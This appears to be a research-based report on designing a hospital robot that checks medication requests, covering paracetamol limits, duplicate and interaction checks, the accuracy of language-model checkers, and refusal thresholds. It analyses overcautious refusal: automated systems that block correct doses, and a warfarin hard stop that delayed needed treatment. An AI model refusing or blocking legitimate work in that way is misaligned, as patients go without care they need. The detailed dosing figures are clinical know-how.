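One gram of paracetamol is a normal single dose for most adults, but the robot needs a patient's recent weight and kidney result to check whether it is too much for them. *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose* (Cabrera-Diaz, Zaugg and colleagues, 2020) gives limits of 15 mg/kg per dose and 60 mg/kg per day. For a 48 kg woman, these are 720 mg and 2.88 g, so a third 1 g dose in a day would put her over the daily limit. At the Swiss hospital in the study, 30% of patients under 50 kg exceeded their daily limit at least once. Poor kidney function also lowers the limit. Prescribing information on Medthority, a website for clinicians, allows only one co-codamol 30/500 tablet every six hours if the kidneys filter 10 to 50 ml a minute.

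This check usually goes wrong because the weight is missing or old. The Swiss hospital's software searched the administration record every five minutes for paracetamol overdoses, and 57% of its 64,921 alerts in 2017 were about weights that were missing or more than two weeks old. It skipped the calculation when the weight was old, and if nurses had missed a scheduled weighing, it did not look for an earlier weight. It would be better to calculate with the last known weight and tell the nurse how old it is.

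The next two checks use the times and amounts of earlier doses. The patient last had paracetamol at 14:00, and the minimum gap is four hours, so the co-codamol is two hours too early. For the running total, the robot adds the requested dose to everything the patient has had in the previous 24 hours:

1 g (20:00) + 1 g (02:00) + 1 g (08:00) + 1 g (14:00) + 1 g (requested) = 5 g

The limit is 4 g, so the request fails both checks. The checks also give different times for when the patient can have her tablets. The four-hour gap ends at 18:00, but a dose then would still bring the 24-hour total to 5 g, because last night's 20:00 dose would be only 22 hours old. The earliest safe time is 20:00, and the robot should tell the nurse this when it refuses.

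The emc sheet sets its maximum of eight co-codamol tablets for "any 24 hour period", so the robot needs to keep a rolling total. Counting from midnight is simpler but would be a mistake in this case. The patient has had only 3 g since midnight, so the co-codamol would bring her to exactly 4 g and the robot would fetch it.

Rolling totals also cause false alarms. If a nurse gives this evening's scheduled paracetamol at 19:50 instead of 20:00, yesterday evening's dose still counts and the total reaches 5 g. Cabrera-Diaz and colleagues found that small shifts like this produced many false alerts. Ignoring doses more than 23.5 hours old would remove most of them. The check would still stop the co-codamol at 16:00, when the oldest dose is 20 hours old.

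The Swiss software flagged 34 of the 39 patients who received more than 5 g in a day, but only 645 of the 2,276 who received between 4 and 5 g. It missed patients mainly because of a programming oversight. Nurses could record a dose up to an hour ahead, but the software checked the total on entry and left out any dose whose recorded time had not yet come. Short-interval alerts also hid some daily-total alerts. The study counted overdoses by calendar day while the software used a rolling total, so the comparison isn't exact. A robot could avoid the oversight by recalculating from the whole record at each request. It would also have to include the dose it is about to fetch, whereas the Swiss software only checked doses that nurses had already entered.

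At this hospital, duplicates like the co-codamol, where a patient had a second paracetamol product or an extra as-needed order, explained less than 2.9% of doses above 4 g. Switching patients from a drip to tablets without allowing for the last infusion caused 88%. Adding up the paracetamol from all products and routes catches both errors. Most of these overdoses lasted one day, and nobody received more than 6 g.

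### Duplicates that the prescriber intended

To find drugs of the same class, the robot needs each current medicine's class code and start and stop dates. The usual rule flags any two medicines whose classes match and whose dates overlap. Yang, Lo and colleagues (2018), in *A Clinical Decision Support Engine Based on a National Medication Repository*, applied this rule at a teaching hospital in Taipei, using the fourth ATC level as the class. It flagged 13% of the prescriptions it examined, and doctors cancelled the order in 42% of those cases. *Safer prescription of drugs* reports that Catalan doctors accepted a similar share, 46%, of alerts about the five most common duplicate pairs, which included paracetamol with paracetamol and paracetamol with a paracetamol–tramadol combination. Some of the rejected alerts were surely right, but many must have concerned combinations that the doctors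 wanted.

*Duplicate prescriptions* (Heck, Krichevsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes accepting established combinations, such as an opioid with a non-opioid painkiller, and grading other duplicates from 1 to 3. Grade 1 is two drugs with overlapping effects, and grade 2 is two drugs of one class, such as ibuprofen and diclofenac. Grade 3 is the same drug prescribed twice, above its daily maximum, such as paracetamol alone plus a paracetamol combination. Paracetamol with ibuprofen is grade 1, though many doctors prescribe that pair on purpose. The grades are a good guide to what a clinician should review first, but a robot should not refuse every graded combination.

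It is acceptable for a patient to have both of the paracetamol orders in the example. NHS Fife's *Paracetamol combinations* (2025) tells patients that they may use both paracetamol and co-codamol if they take no more than two paracetamol-containing tablets at a time and leave four to six hours between doses. A robot that refused co-codamol to anyone with a paracetamol order would often be wrong, so a robot has to judge each dose when someone asks for it.

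Matching drugs by ingredient or class is not enough to identify duplicate opioids. A patient with cancer may take slow-release morphine twice a day and quick-acting morphine when the pain breaks through, so the ingredient and class match even though both doses are intended. The robot can recognise this pattern if it knows each drug's formulation and whether each order is scheduled or as-needed. Two slow-release opioids would be much more suspicious.

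Rizk and Swan (2021) developed and tested real-time alerts at a Houston hospital to detect patients with orders for two as-needed opioids for the same level of pain. Hospital policy allowed such orders if the drugs differed in route or formulation and the instructions made clear which to use, for example oxycodone tablets, or intravenous morphine if the patient can't swallow. The alerts identified 32 of the 34 patients with duplicate orders and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 167. They detected only duplication, so a pharmacist then had to decide whether it was appropriate.

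A rule that works for opioids can fail for other drugs. The Houston policy treats two orders with the same route and formulation as an error. Normand and colleagues describe a woman who took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. Their model classified this as a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. A check of the total daily dose would not have flagged the two tablets, because 3.75 mg is well under the usual daily maximum of 10 mg.

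Adding up doses does not help detect duplicate anticoagulants, which stop blood from clotting, because the drugs differ. *Therapeutic duplication of anticoagulants* (Rahmanzade, Cabrera Diaz and colleagues, 2020) reports on 1,663 patients at the same Swiss hospital who received at least two anticoagulants within a year. For 1,542, the drugs did not overlap or were an accepted combination, such as heparin with a warfarin-type drug. The other 121 received a combination they should not have. The researchers could study 107 of these patients, eight of whom then had a marked fall in haemoglobin, a sign of bleeding.

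Warfarin takes days to work, so doctors continue heparin injections in the meantime. Newer anticoagulants such as apixaban work within hours, so the first tablet should replace the next injection. *CORESS Feedback*, from a confidential reporting scheme for surgeons, describes a 76-year-old man whose doctors tried to "bridge" him from enoxaparin, a type of heparin, to apixaban by prescribing both at once on separate charts.

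The fourth-level ATC rule would miss this error because enoxaparin and apixaban are in different groups at that level. Nearly nine in ten of the harmful Swiss combinations were of this kind. The third level groups them together, but it also includes aspirin and clopidogrel, which doctors rightly combine after fitting a coronary stent. For anticoagulants, a hospital would do better to list the permitted pairs, with the reason and an end date for each overlap. The robot could then refuse unlisted pairs and ask about any overlap that has passed its end date.

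### Interactions and allergies

An interaction check needs a full list of the patient's current medicines, including those brought from home, and a table of interacting pairs with the severity of each interaction. If the patient in the example also took diazepam, a sedative, combining it with the codeine could make her very drowsy and slow her breathing. Refusing every pair in the table would be too strict. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 interaction alerts that primary care clinicians had dismissed, and the most common reason, given in 44% of cases, was that they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended. Reviewers still judged 158 of the dismissals inappropriate, mostly because the drugs could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous overstimulation of the nervous system. The table should therefore separate pairs that nobody should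 take together from those that are safe with monitoring. For pairs that need monitoring, the robot can ask for a blood pressure reading or a blood test before it hands over the drug.

For allergies, the robot compares each ingredient and its class with the allergies on record. A common problem is an entry that lists a side effect as an allergy, such as "codeine" for someone it once made sick. The robot can't tell the two apart unless the entry includes the reaction. Studies disagree about how far to trust allergy alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians were right to dismiss them in 63% to 100% of cases. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that, at two Saudi hospitals, reviewers found allergy alerts were the kind that staff most often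 dismissed wrongly. A severe allergic reaction can kill, and another painkiller is usually available, so it seems reasonable for the robot to hold back co-codamol, which contains codeine, until someone has confirmed what the earlier reaction was.

### When the record is wrong

Suppose the patient never took the 14:00 paracetamol. A nurse recorded it as given, but the patient was asleep and the tablets are still in a cup by the bed. She has had 3 g in the last 24 hours, and her last dose was eight hours ago. The co-codamol would bring her to 4 g, which the limit allows. The robot would wrongly refuse it, however accurate its arithmetic, because its total includes the dose she never took.

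One remedy is to store the evidence for each dose, such as whether a nurse watched the patient swallow the tablets, scanned the packet, or only ticked a box. The robot can then calculate a high total from every recorded dose and a low total from only those that someone saw the patient take. If the low total is over the limit, the robot refuses. If the high total is within the limit, the dose passes this check. Here, if a nurse saw the patient take the other three doses, the high total is 5 g, which is over the limit, and the low total is 4 g, which is within it. The robot should therefore ask whether the patient took the 14:00 tablets. The same reasoning applies to the four-hour gap. Nobody appears to have tested this on a robot, and it would fail if nurses began answering "no" automatically.

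Doses missing from the robot's records are harder to deal with, since even the high total leaves them out. Some are recorded in a different computer system. The emergency department and intensive care unit at the Swiss hospital used separate medication software, so a robot on a ward might not see paracetamol that the patient had in the emergency department an hour earlier. A shared national record only partly solves this problem. Taiwan's PharmaCloud collects prescriptions from across the country, but clinics had 24 hours to upload them, and the Taipei hospital had patients' permission to view them in only a quarter of visits. PharmaCloud also lists what doctors prescribed, which is not always what patients took. Normand and colleagues' model wrongly treated prescriptions as proof that the patient had taken the drug.

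When a patient has just arrived on the ward, the robot should ask what medication she has already had that day. Once she has been there for 24 hours, doses from before her arrival no longer affect the running total, but tablets she brought with her and takes herself still might.

Spoken orders can also leave a gap in the record. A doctor may tell a nurse to give a dose at once but not enter the order until half an hour later, and in the meantime a colleague could ask for the same drug for the same patient. The robot could repeat the patient, drug and dose aloud, make a provisional entry under the nurse's name and count the dose immediately. It should also check the live record again just before handing over the tablets, because another nurse may have given a dose while the robot was on its way.

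### How accurate automated checkers are

Fixed rules work well for sums like the one in the co-codamol example, but poorly for judging whether a doctor had a reason for the prescription. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can make some of these judgements.

Normand and colleagues ran an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025 on the general practice records of 277 patients. The model flagged a concern for all 206 patients who had a medication problem, and for 12 of the 71 who had none. But it got everything right, including the problems and the remedy, for only 47% of patients. A robot that refuses an instruction for the wrong reason sends the nurse to check the wrong thing. About 86% of the failures came from misjudging the context, such as the patient's frailty or the way British doctors prescribe, and 14% came from wrong facts. The clinician who marked the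 answers could see them while deciding what was correct, which probably raised the model's scores.

The model was also inconsistent. When the researchers reran it on the same records, patients it had first cleared stayed clear only 63% of the time. A robot that relied on it might refuse a dose and then fetch it five minutes later, even though nothing had changed.

Liu and colleagues' checker did better on a narrower task. It flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions and 15 of the 151 good ones. Without it, two pharmacists with only one or two years' experience found 34 of the faulty ones. With its help, they found 61 and correctly dismissed 10 of the 15 false alarms. Only five of the prescriptions contained a duplication and none contained a serious interaction, so the study can't show how well the checker detects either. The checker also assessed each prescription without earlier medicines, allergies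 or kidney results, so it could not have connected the paracetamol and the co-codamol if they had been on separate prescriptions.

*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested how well five chatbots could find 270 known problems in 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The best, Kimi, found 70%, and ChatGPT found 45%, though the researchers used one of its older and smaller models. Each chatbot found between half and three-quarters of the 12 duplicates. The score did not account for false alarms, so objecting to prescriptions that were fine did not lower it.

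| Study | Checker and task | Problems found | Correct cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizk and Swan | Fixed rules; duplicate as-needed opioid orders | 32 of 34 (94%) | 7 of 167 (4%) |
| Cabrera-Diaz and colleagues | Fixed rules; more than 5 g of paracetamol in a day | 34 of 39 (87%) | Not measured |
| Cabrera-Diaz and colleagues | Fixed rules; 4–5 g of paracetamol in a day | 645 of 2,276 (28%) | Not measured |
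| Normand and colleagues | Language model; any medication problem in a patient's record | 206 of 206 (100%) | 12 of 71 (17%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Language model with package inserts; outpatient prescriptions | 62 of 62 (100%) | 15 of 151 (10%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Pharmacists alone; the same prescriptions | 34 of 62 (55%) | 9 of 151 (6%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Pharmacists with the language model; the same prescriptions | 61 of 62 (98%) | 5 of 151 (3%) |
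| Huang and colleagues | Five chatbots; competition prescriptions | 122 to 190 of 270 (45–70%) | Not measured |

The rows can't be used to rank the checkers because the tasks differ so much. Finding two opioid orders for the same pain level is far easier than reviewing everything a frail 80-year-old takes. Even a pharmacist and a model working together can do badly on harder material. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested this pairing on 91 prescribing errors from 16 specialties. They caught 61% of the errors, and 43% of their warnings were wrong. The share of wrong warnings would be higher on a ward where harmful instructions are rarer.

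The models in these studies are smaller or older than the best ones of late 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of judgement, but they still could not detect a dose that nobody recorded. For now it makes sense to let fixed rules calculate doses, the gaps between them and totals, and to let the robot refuse only when one of those rules finds a conflict. A language model could also read the free-text notes. If it found "asleep, tablets left at bedside" next to the 14:00 entry, the robot could ask the nurse about that dose before deciding whether to refuse.

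## Setting the level of risk at which the robot refuses

Suppose the nurse doesn't know whether the patient swallowed the 14:00 paracetamol, and the patient can't remember. The robot has asked and is still unsure, so it must either fetch a dose that may be too much or refuse one that the patient may need. How sure it should be before refusing depends on how bad each mistake would be. The calculation is simple, but the numbers it requires are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from patients who got their medicines late, or not at all, for reasons unrelated to robots.

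### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the instruction is harmful. H is the harm that the robot avoids by refusing a harmful instruction, and D is the harm it does by refusing or delaying a correct one. If the robot carries out the instruction, the expected harm is p × H. If it refuses, the expected harm is (1 − p) × D. Refusing is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

which rearranges to

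p > D ÷ (D + H)

If a harmful dose is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the robot should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's original formula as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and their H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a robot, refusing takes the place of treating, so replacing B with the harm that refusing avoids, and their H with the harm of a needless refusal, gives the same threshold.

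Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, which would be easy to do here. A "harmful" instruction should mean one that nobody ought to carry out, such as a true overdose, even though many patients would escape injury. H is then the average harm from such instructions, including the many that cause none. A designer who set p to the chance of liver damage, and also averaged H over patients who mostly escape it, would count the rarity of liver damage twice, and the robot would let too many bad doses through.

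The formula assumes that no more information is available. If asking the nurse takes ten seconds and might settle the matter, the robot should nearly always ask first.

### Why a good detector can refuse too often

An invented example shows how demanding the rule is. A robot receives 10,000 instructions, of which 50 are harmful. Its detector has 90% sensitivity, so it raises an alarm on 45 of the harmful ones. The table compares two versions of the detector, assuming the robot refuses every instruction that raises an alarm. The last two rows show the harm prevented minus the harm caused, where one unit is the harm from one needless refusal.

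| | 95% specificity | 99.5% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions refused | 45 | 45 |
| Harmful instructions carried out | 5 | 5 |
| Correct instructions refused | about 498 | about 50 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 8.3% | 47.5% |
| Net benefit if H is ten times D | −48 | +400 |
| Net benefit if H equals D | −453 | −5 |

If a wrong dose does ten times as much harm as a delay (H = 10D), the threshold is 9.1%. Only the second detector's alarms indicate a risk above that, so only they justify refusing every time. Refusing on every alarm from the first detector does slightly more harm than good, even though it stops nine out of ten harmful doses. In an emergency, when a delay may be as dangerous as a wrong dose, the threshold is 50% and neither detector's alarms justify refusing.

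A quicker way to do the same check is to count the false refusals for each justified one. The first detector makes about 11, so refusing on every alarm is worthwhile only if H is more than about 11 times D. The second makes 1.1, so H has to be more than only 1.1 times D.

The result also depends on how common harmful instructions are. An alarm from the first detector is 18 times as likely on a harmful instruction as on a correct one (90% ÷ 5%), so it multiplies the odds of harm by 18. On this ward, an alarm raises the odds from 50 to 9,950 to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8.3%, which is just below the 9.1% threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 instructions, 2% were harmful instead of 0.5%, so the same alarm was right 27% of the time, well above the threshold. A hospital therefore can't copy another hospital's settings without checking its own rate of harmful instructions.

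These percentages are averages over all alarms, and some alarms are more likely to be correct than others. A request for paracetamol ten minutes after a dose that a nurse watched the patient take is far more likely to be a real duplicate than one that comes ten minutes before the four-hour gap ends. Even a robot with a poor detector could refuse the first request, but it could respond to the second by handing over the tablets and mentioning the time.

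### What a needless refusal costs

*Bedside Medication Management* cites a British study in which omitted doses accounted for 18% of the medication incidents that caused death or serious harm. A trial of a hard stop on warfarin orders ended early because the block had delayed treatment that patients needed.

D depends on how long the refusal lasts. Suppose that staff resolve 95% of false refusals within ten minutes, each causing one unit of harm, and that the other 5% last until the patient misses the dose, each causing 100 units. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The average harm is about six units, and five of them come from the 5% of refusals that lasted until a missed dose. Ensuring that a pharmacist always answers would lower D much more than cutting the usual ten minutes to five.

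The delay also has to be measured from when the dose was due. The *Time Critical Medication QIP 2025 National Report* (2026), from Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine, covers about 18,000 emergency department cases involving insulin or levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease. Only 33.8% of doses came within 30 minutes of the right time, and the average delay was 185 minutes. Of the doses that staff were supposed to give, 40% were more than six hours late or never came. A robot in one of these departments would often receive an instruction for a dose that was already hours late, when even a short refusal could be serious.

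A designer can look up a drug's maximum dose on its product sheet, but the harm from a missed dose is harder to find. *What should patients do if they miss a dose?* reviewed the official information for all British prescription medicines and found that most of it gave no instructions for missed doses. Estimates of D have to come from research on particular drugs, which varies greatly in quality.

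For antibiotics, the most data concern sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, blood pressure also falls dangerously low. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend giving antibiotics ideally within an hour for shock or probable sepsis. They allow three hours if sepsis is only possible and the patient isn't in shock. The guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence for both limits as very low.

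*Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* (Hsieh, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,317 patients at one Taiwanese hospital. Of those who had antibiotics within an hour of arriving, 35.9% died in hospital, compared with 47.4% of the other patients. But the patients who waited longer were also sicker. After the researchers adjusted for this, early treatment was associated with only about a 6% lower risk of death. The risk stayed fairly low for about three hours and then climbed more noticeably. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* found more deaths among children treated after five and a half hours.

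D can also differ between patients who need the same antibiotic. *Mortality and Antibiotic Timing in Deep Learning-Derived Surviving Sepsis Campaign Risk Groups* (Gross, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) used two machine-learning models to sort 34,163 adults with possible sepsis by risk. Among those unlikely to develop shock, death rates were similar whether antibiotics came within one hour or three.

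For patients already in septic shock, *The Role of Combination Antibiotic Therapy in Combatting Drug-Resistant Acinetobacter baumannii Infections* cites an estimate that each hour of delay adds 1.8 percentage points to the death rate. If that harm builds up evenly, a 20-minute refusal would cause 0.6 extra deaths per 100 patients. Suppose the robot refused because the record showed an earlier dose. One extra dose of a penicillin-type antibiotic very rarely causes such serious harm, so the harm from giving it (H) would be smaller than the harm from delay (D). The robot should therefore hand over the drug unless it is well over 50% sure that the dose is a duplicate.

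A robot on a ward would mostly carry doses after the first, which have been studied less. In *Prevalence, risk factors, and outcomes associated with delayed second doses of antibiotics*, Cook, Schuler and colleagues (2023) looked at 449 sepsis patients in Boston. For 27.4% of them, the second dose was late by at least a quarter of the dosing interval, which means two hours for a drug given every eight. The study found no clear link between late doses and death overall. Outside intensive care, though, 9 of the 49 patients with a late dose died, compared with 7 of the other 122. The difference is large, but it rests on 16 deaths, and the patients with late doses may have been sicker in ways the records didn't show. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a late second dose is harmless on an ordinary ward.

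**Insulin.** *Insulin*, a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), quotes estimates that in 2017 about 9,600 people needed rescue treatment in hospital after a severe episode of low blood sugar, and another 2,200 developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid, because they had too little insulin. These figures count emergencies, not how many excessive or withheld doses it took to cause them, so they don't show that H is about four times D.

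*Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* found that forgotten or omitted insulin was the presumed cause of 91 of 276 ketoacidosis admissions (33%) to a Norwegian hospital among people already known to have type 1 diabetes. These figures can't give the risk from one late dose, because they leave out everyone who missed a dose and stayed well.

**Anti-seizure drugs.** *Does missing medication acutely change seizure risk?* (Goldenholz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) followed 27 people with drug-resistant epilepsy for ten months while they logged every seizure and missed dose on their phones. Seizures were no more likely on the day after a missed dose. Tests with simulated seizures showed that the method would have detected even a 5% chance of a seizure after each missed dose, but not a 1% chance.

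*When regulation disrupts treatment*, a 2026 survey of neurologists by de Leon Ernst and colleagues, concerns something very like a false refusal. American pharmacies often can't refill a prescription for a controlled drug until one to three days before the patient runs out, so the patient goes without if the pharmacy then has none in stock. The rule exists to prevent misuse, yet only 1% of the neurologists reported misuse of lacosamide, one of the anti-seizure drugs it affects. Almost all of them (96%) had come across seizures that followed missed doses. The neurologists also described broken bones, lost jobs and prolonged seizures among patients who had gone without their medicine.

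Both findings can be true, because a neurologist who sees hundreds of patients needs only one bad case to answer yes, and a patient whose pharmacy runs out of a drug can miss several doses in a row. D for a regular anti-seizure drug is probably small for the first few hours and grows over days. However, Goldenholz's volunteers were already having at least three seizures a month, so the result may not apply to someone whose epilepsy is well controlled and who has more to lose from a single seizure.

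**Parkinson's drugs.** Levodopa wears off quickly, and a delay of more than 30 minutes can make symptoms worse, according to HSSIB's *Medication not given*. The report describes the care of an 85-year-old man who spent three days in an emergency department. He missed seven of his 18 doses and got three late. After he moved to a ward he lost the ability to swallow, and he died four weeks later. The death certificate listed a chest infection, Parkinson's and frailty, so nobody can say how much the missed doses contributed. But a patient who can't swallow can't take the next tablet, so one delay can lead to others.

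A robot could easily have made things worse for this man. He took two strengths of the same levodopa combination together, four times a day, which a simple check for duplicate ingredients would flag. His son and his GP's summary record gave different doses, and staff trusted the record, which was wrong. A robot that compared his usual dose with that record would have found a conflict and refused a correct instruction.

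Single cases can't show how often delayed doses cause harm. *Optimization of inpatient medication administration among persons with Parkinson’s disease* reports that, in one study, 47% of patients had hospital dose intervals that differed from their home schedule by more than 30 minutes on average, and these patients stayed in hospital longer. Severity of illness could partly explain the link, since sicker patients stay longer and are harder to treat on time.

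**Pain relief.** When pain medicine is delayed, much of the harm is the pain the patient feels while waiting. An hour of severe pain after a hip operation is bad even if it causes no complications, and D grows with every minute the patient waits. How much weight to give that pain against a small risk of slowed breathing is a matter of judgement. Oxford University Hospitals (2023) told staff to give regular opioids for severe chronic pain within two hours, and insulin, anti-seizure drugs and Parkinson's drugs within 30 to 60 minutes.

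### Thresholds by drug and purpose

The Oxford leaflet could be a starting point for a robot's settings. It sorts medicines into three groups: those to give immediately (such as adrenaline for anaphylaxis), those to give within 30 to 60 minutes, and those to give within two hours. But these time limits cover only the danger of delay. Anticoagulants are in the 30-to-60-minute group, yet a wrong dose can be catastrophic. Clinical Services Journal's *Review highlights ongoing risk of harm linked to electronic patient record systems* describes a four-year-old girl who received five incorrect doses of a blood-thinning drug after someone entered the prescription wrongly. The software did not catch the error, which contributed to bleeding around her brain.

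The robot needs the reason for the prescription as well as the name of the drug, because the same drug can be more urgent for one use than for another. Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Defining time critical medicines*, a guide for NHS staff, points out that aspirin is urgent for an acute stroke but much less so when taken daily to prevent another stroke. Amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, is urgent during resuscitation but less so as a daily tablet. If the order doesn't give the reason, it would be safer to assume the more urgent use when calculating D.

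The table shows how thresholds might vary. The ratios of H to D are invented, and a hospital's own pharmacists, doctors and nurses would have to replace them.

| Possible conflict | H ÷ D for a 10-minute refusal | Threshold | H ÷ D for a 2-hour refusal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly methotrexate for arthritis, requested twice in one week | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| As-needed opioid for a patient who is already drowsy | 50 | 2% | 10 | 9% |
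| Levodopa at twice the recorded dose | 10 | 9% | 1 | 50% |
| First antibiotic in septic shock, possibly a duplicate | 1 | 50% | 0.1 | 91% |

Methotrexate is at one extreme because extra doses can destroy the bone marrow, while a patient with arthritis can safely wait a day for the next tablet. The robot should therefore refuse to give it on even a slight suspicion of an error, but should refuse to give the antibiotic only if it is nearly certain of one.

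The levodopa row implies that a refusal can be right at first but become wrong if nobody responds. Suppose the robot estimates a 20% chance of a real overdose. That justifies holding the tablets for ten minutes while a pharmacist checks, but not for two hours. If nobody has answered by then, continuing to refuse is the more harmful choice, and the robot should hand over the tablets with a warning if the nurse still wants them.

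### Putting different harms on one scale

The rule needs H and D in the same unit, and a fair objection is that no such unit exists. People will disagree about how many hours of pain are as bad as one damaged liver, and more data won't settle the disagreement.

A hospital that leaves the ratio out still makes this judgement. If it let the first invented detector refuse on every alarm, it would be treating a harmful dose as at least 11 times as bad as a blocked one. Choosing the number openly is better because a nurse or a patient can then argue with it.

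Designers could set the threshold by asking clinicians to compare the harms directly. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries this approach for treatment decisions. For the robot, nurses and pharmacists could be asked how many needless refusals of levodopa they would accept to prevent one double dose. If the answer is three, H is three times D and the threshold is 25%. These answers may not match a calculation from outcome data. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that thresholds from the original model often look implausible compared with what doctors do. A mismatch can mean that the doctors are wrong or that the calculation left something out.

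Another approach is to add up measurable costs. Almond and Freeman Carney (2026), of the charity Parkinson's UK, describe an online tool that estimates what late and missed Parkinson's doses cost hospitals in longer stays, staff time, readmissions and deaths. Designers could start from this estimate, but it is probably too low because it leaves out the hour in which someone can't move or speak.

Patients may also weigh the harms differently from the people who set the threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this by multiplying one of the harms by a weight. If a patient minds a delay twice as much as the hospital assumed, D doubles, and a threshold of 9.1% rises to 16.7%.

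Often the disagreement won't affect the decision. Sensitivity analysis checks this by repeating the calculation with every value a reasonable person might hold. Suppose the members of a hospital committee put H anywhere from 2 to 50 times D. The second invented detector needs H to be only 1.1 times D, so all of them should let it refuse. The first needs H to be 11 times D, so they would have to settle their disagreement before letting it refuse. If they couldn't, the cautious choice would be to let that detector only warn.

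### Patients who differ from the average

An average risk can be wrong for nearly every patient it covers. *The Influence of Nurse-Led Interventions on Diseases Management in Patients with Diabetes* cites a 2017 audit in which about 1 in 25 hospital patients with type 1 diabetes developed ketoacidosis during their stay, compared with 1 in 800 with type 2. On a ward with nine type 2 patients for every type 1 patient, the average would be about 1 in 200, which is eight times too low for the type 1 patients and four times too high for the others. A robot that used one value of D for all of them would be too ready to withhold insulin from the type 1 patients, who need it most.

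Designers could set separate thresholds wherever the record shows a difference that matters, such as the type of diabetes or the presence of shock, but each split leaves fewer patients to learn from, which limits how far they can divide the data. Cook and colleagues studied 449 patients, but their most worrying result came from a subgroup with 16 deaths. Djulbegovic and colleagues accept that nobody can know in advance how a treatment will benefit or harm an individual. They recommend using data from groups of patients to build models that predict risk from several characteristics at once.

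A nurse may know things about a patient that aren't in the record, such as that his blood sugar climbs quickly or that he panics when his tablets are late. When she says that a delay would be worse than usual, the robot should raise its estimate of D, even if her remark isn't evidence that the dose is correct.

### When the probability is wrong

The rule also assumes that p is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 20% of the instructions given a 20% chance of harm turn out to be harmful. A detector can be good at ranking instructions from safest to most dangerous and still give percentages that are far too high. If it gives 20% when the true figure is 2%, a robot with a 9.1% threshold will refuse doses that it should hand over.

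Fixed rules don't produce a probability. The paracetamol check only gives a daily total, such as 4 g or 5 g. To estimate how likely an alarm is to be right, a hospital has to have pharmacists review a run of alarms and count how many were right. It should do this separately for each kind of alarm, because a daily total based on doses a nurse watched the patient take will be right more often than one based on ticked boxes. Nobody appears to have published such figures for a robot that handles medicines.

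Small errors in p add little expected harm, because refusing and complying do equal expected harm at the threshold. Suppose that H is ten times D, and the robot refuses because it estimates p at 12% when the true figure is 7%. Taking D as one unit, refusing does 0.93 units of expected harm, and complying would have done 0.70. If the true figure is 1%, refusing does 0.99 units and complying would have done only 0.10. Designers should therefore worry most about large errors, which are most likely when the robot moves to a new ward or the hospital changes its record system. Until pharmacists have reviewed enough alarms in the new setting, the robot could warn staff about these conflicts and refuse only where even a low estimate of p is above the threshold.

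Pharmacists would have to review a random sample of the doses that the robot handed over without raising an alarm, as well as the alarms themselves, because some harmful instructions never trigger one. If they review only the alarms, the hospital will underestimate how many of its instructions are harmful and overestimate the detector's sensitivity.

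## Choosing between a warning, a pause and a block, and who can overrule it

A designer who has set a threshold knows when the robot should object, but still has to decide how firmly. When a nurse asks for co-codamol two hours after a dose of paracetamol, the robot could hand over the tablets and mention the earlier dose, or hold them until she answers a question. It could also call a pharmacist, or keep the compartment shut whatever she says. Hospitals have faced the same choice for decades with prescribing software, and nearly all the evidence comes from studying that software.

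### A trial that ended early

The best evidence on blocking comes from a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007 and published in 2010. It concerned the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. In Penn Medicine's account of the trial, Strom calls this interaction one of the very few that research has shown to matter.

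The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all junior doctors, to two groups. In the first group, a doctor who ordered one drug for a patient already on the other saw a message that the computer could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the doctor could get past it either by entering one particular reason for the antibiotic, preventing a type of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. Strom called this a "nearly hard stop". In the second group, a pharmacist phoned the doctor about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

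The researchers counted a response as desired if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Doctors responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts in the blocked group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the other (13.5%). But the trial ended early, after six months, because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), a post on a doctor's blog, describes each delay. One patient started the antibiotic three days late, although the hospital's infection specialists had recommended it, and another never started it. The other two received warfarin one day and three days late. None of the four was harmed, according to Penn Medicine.

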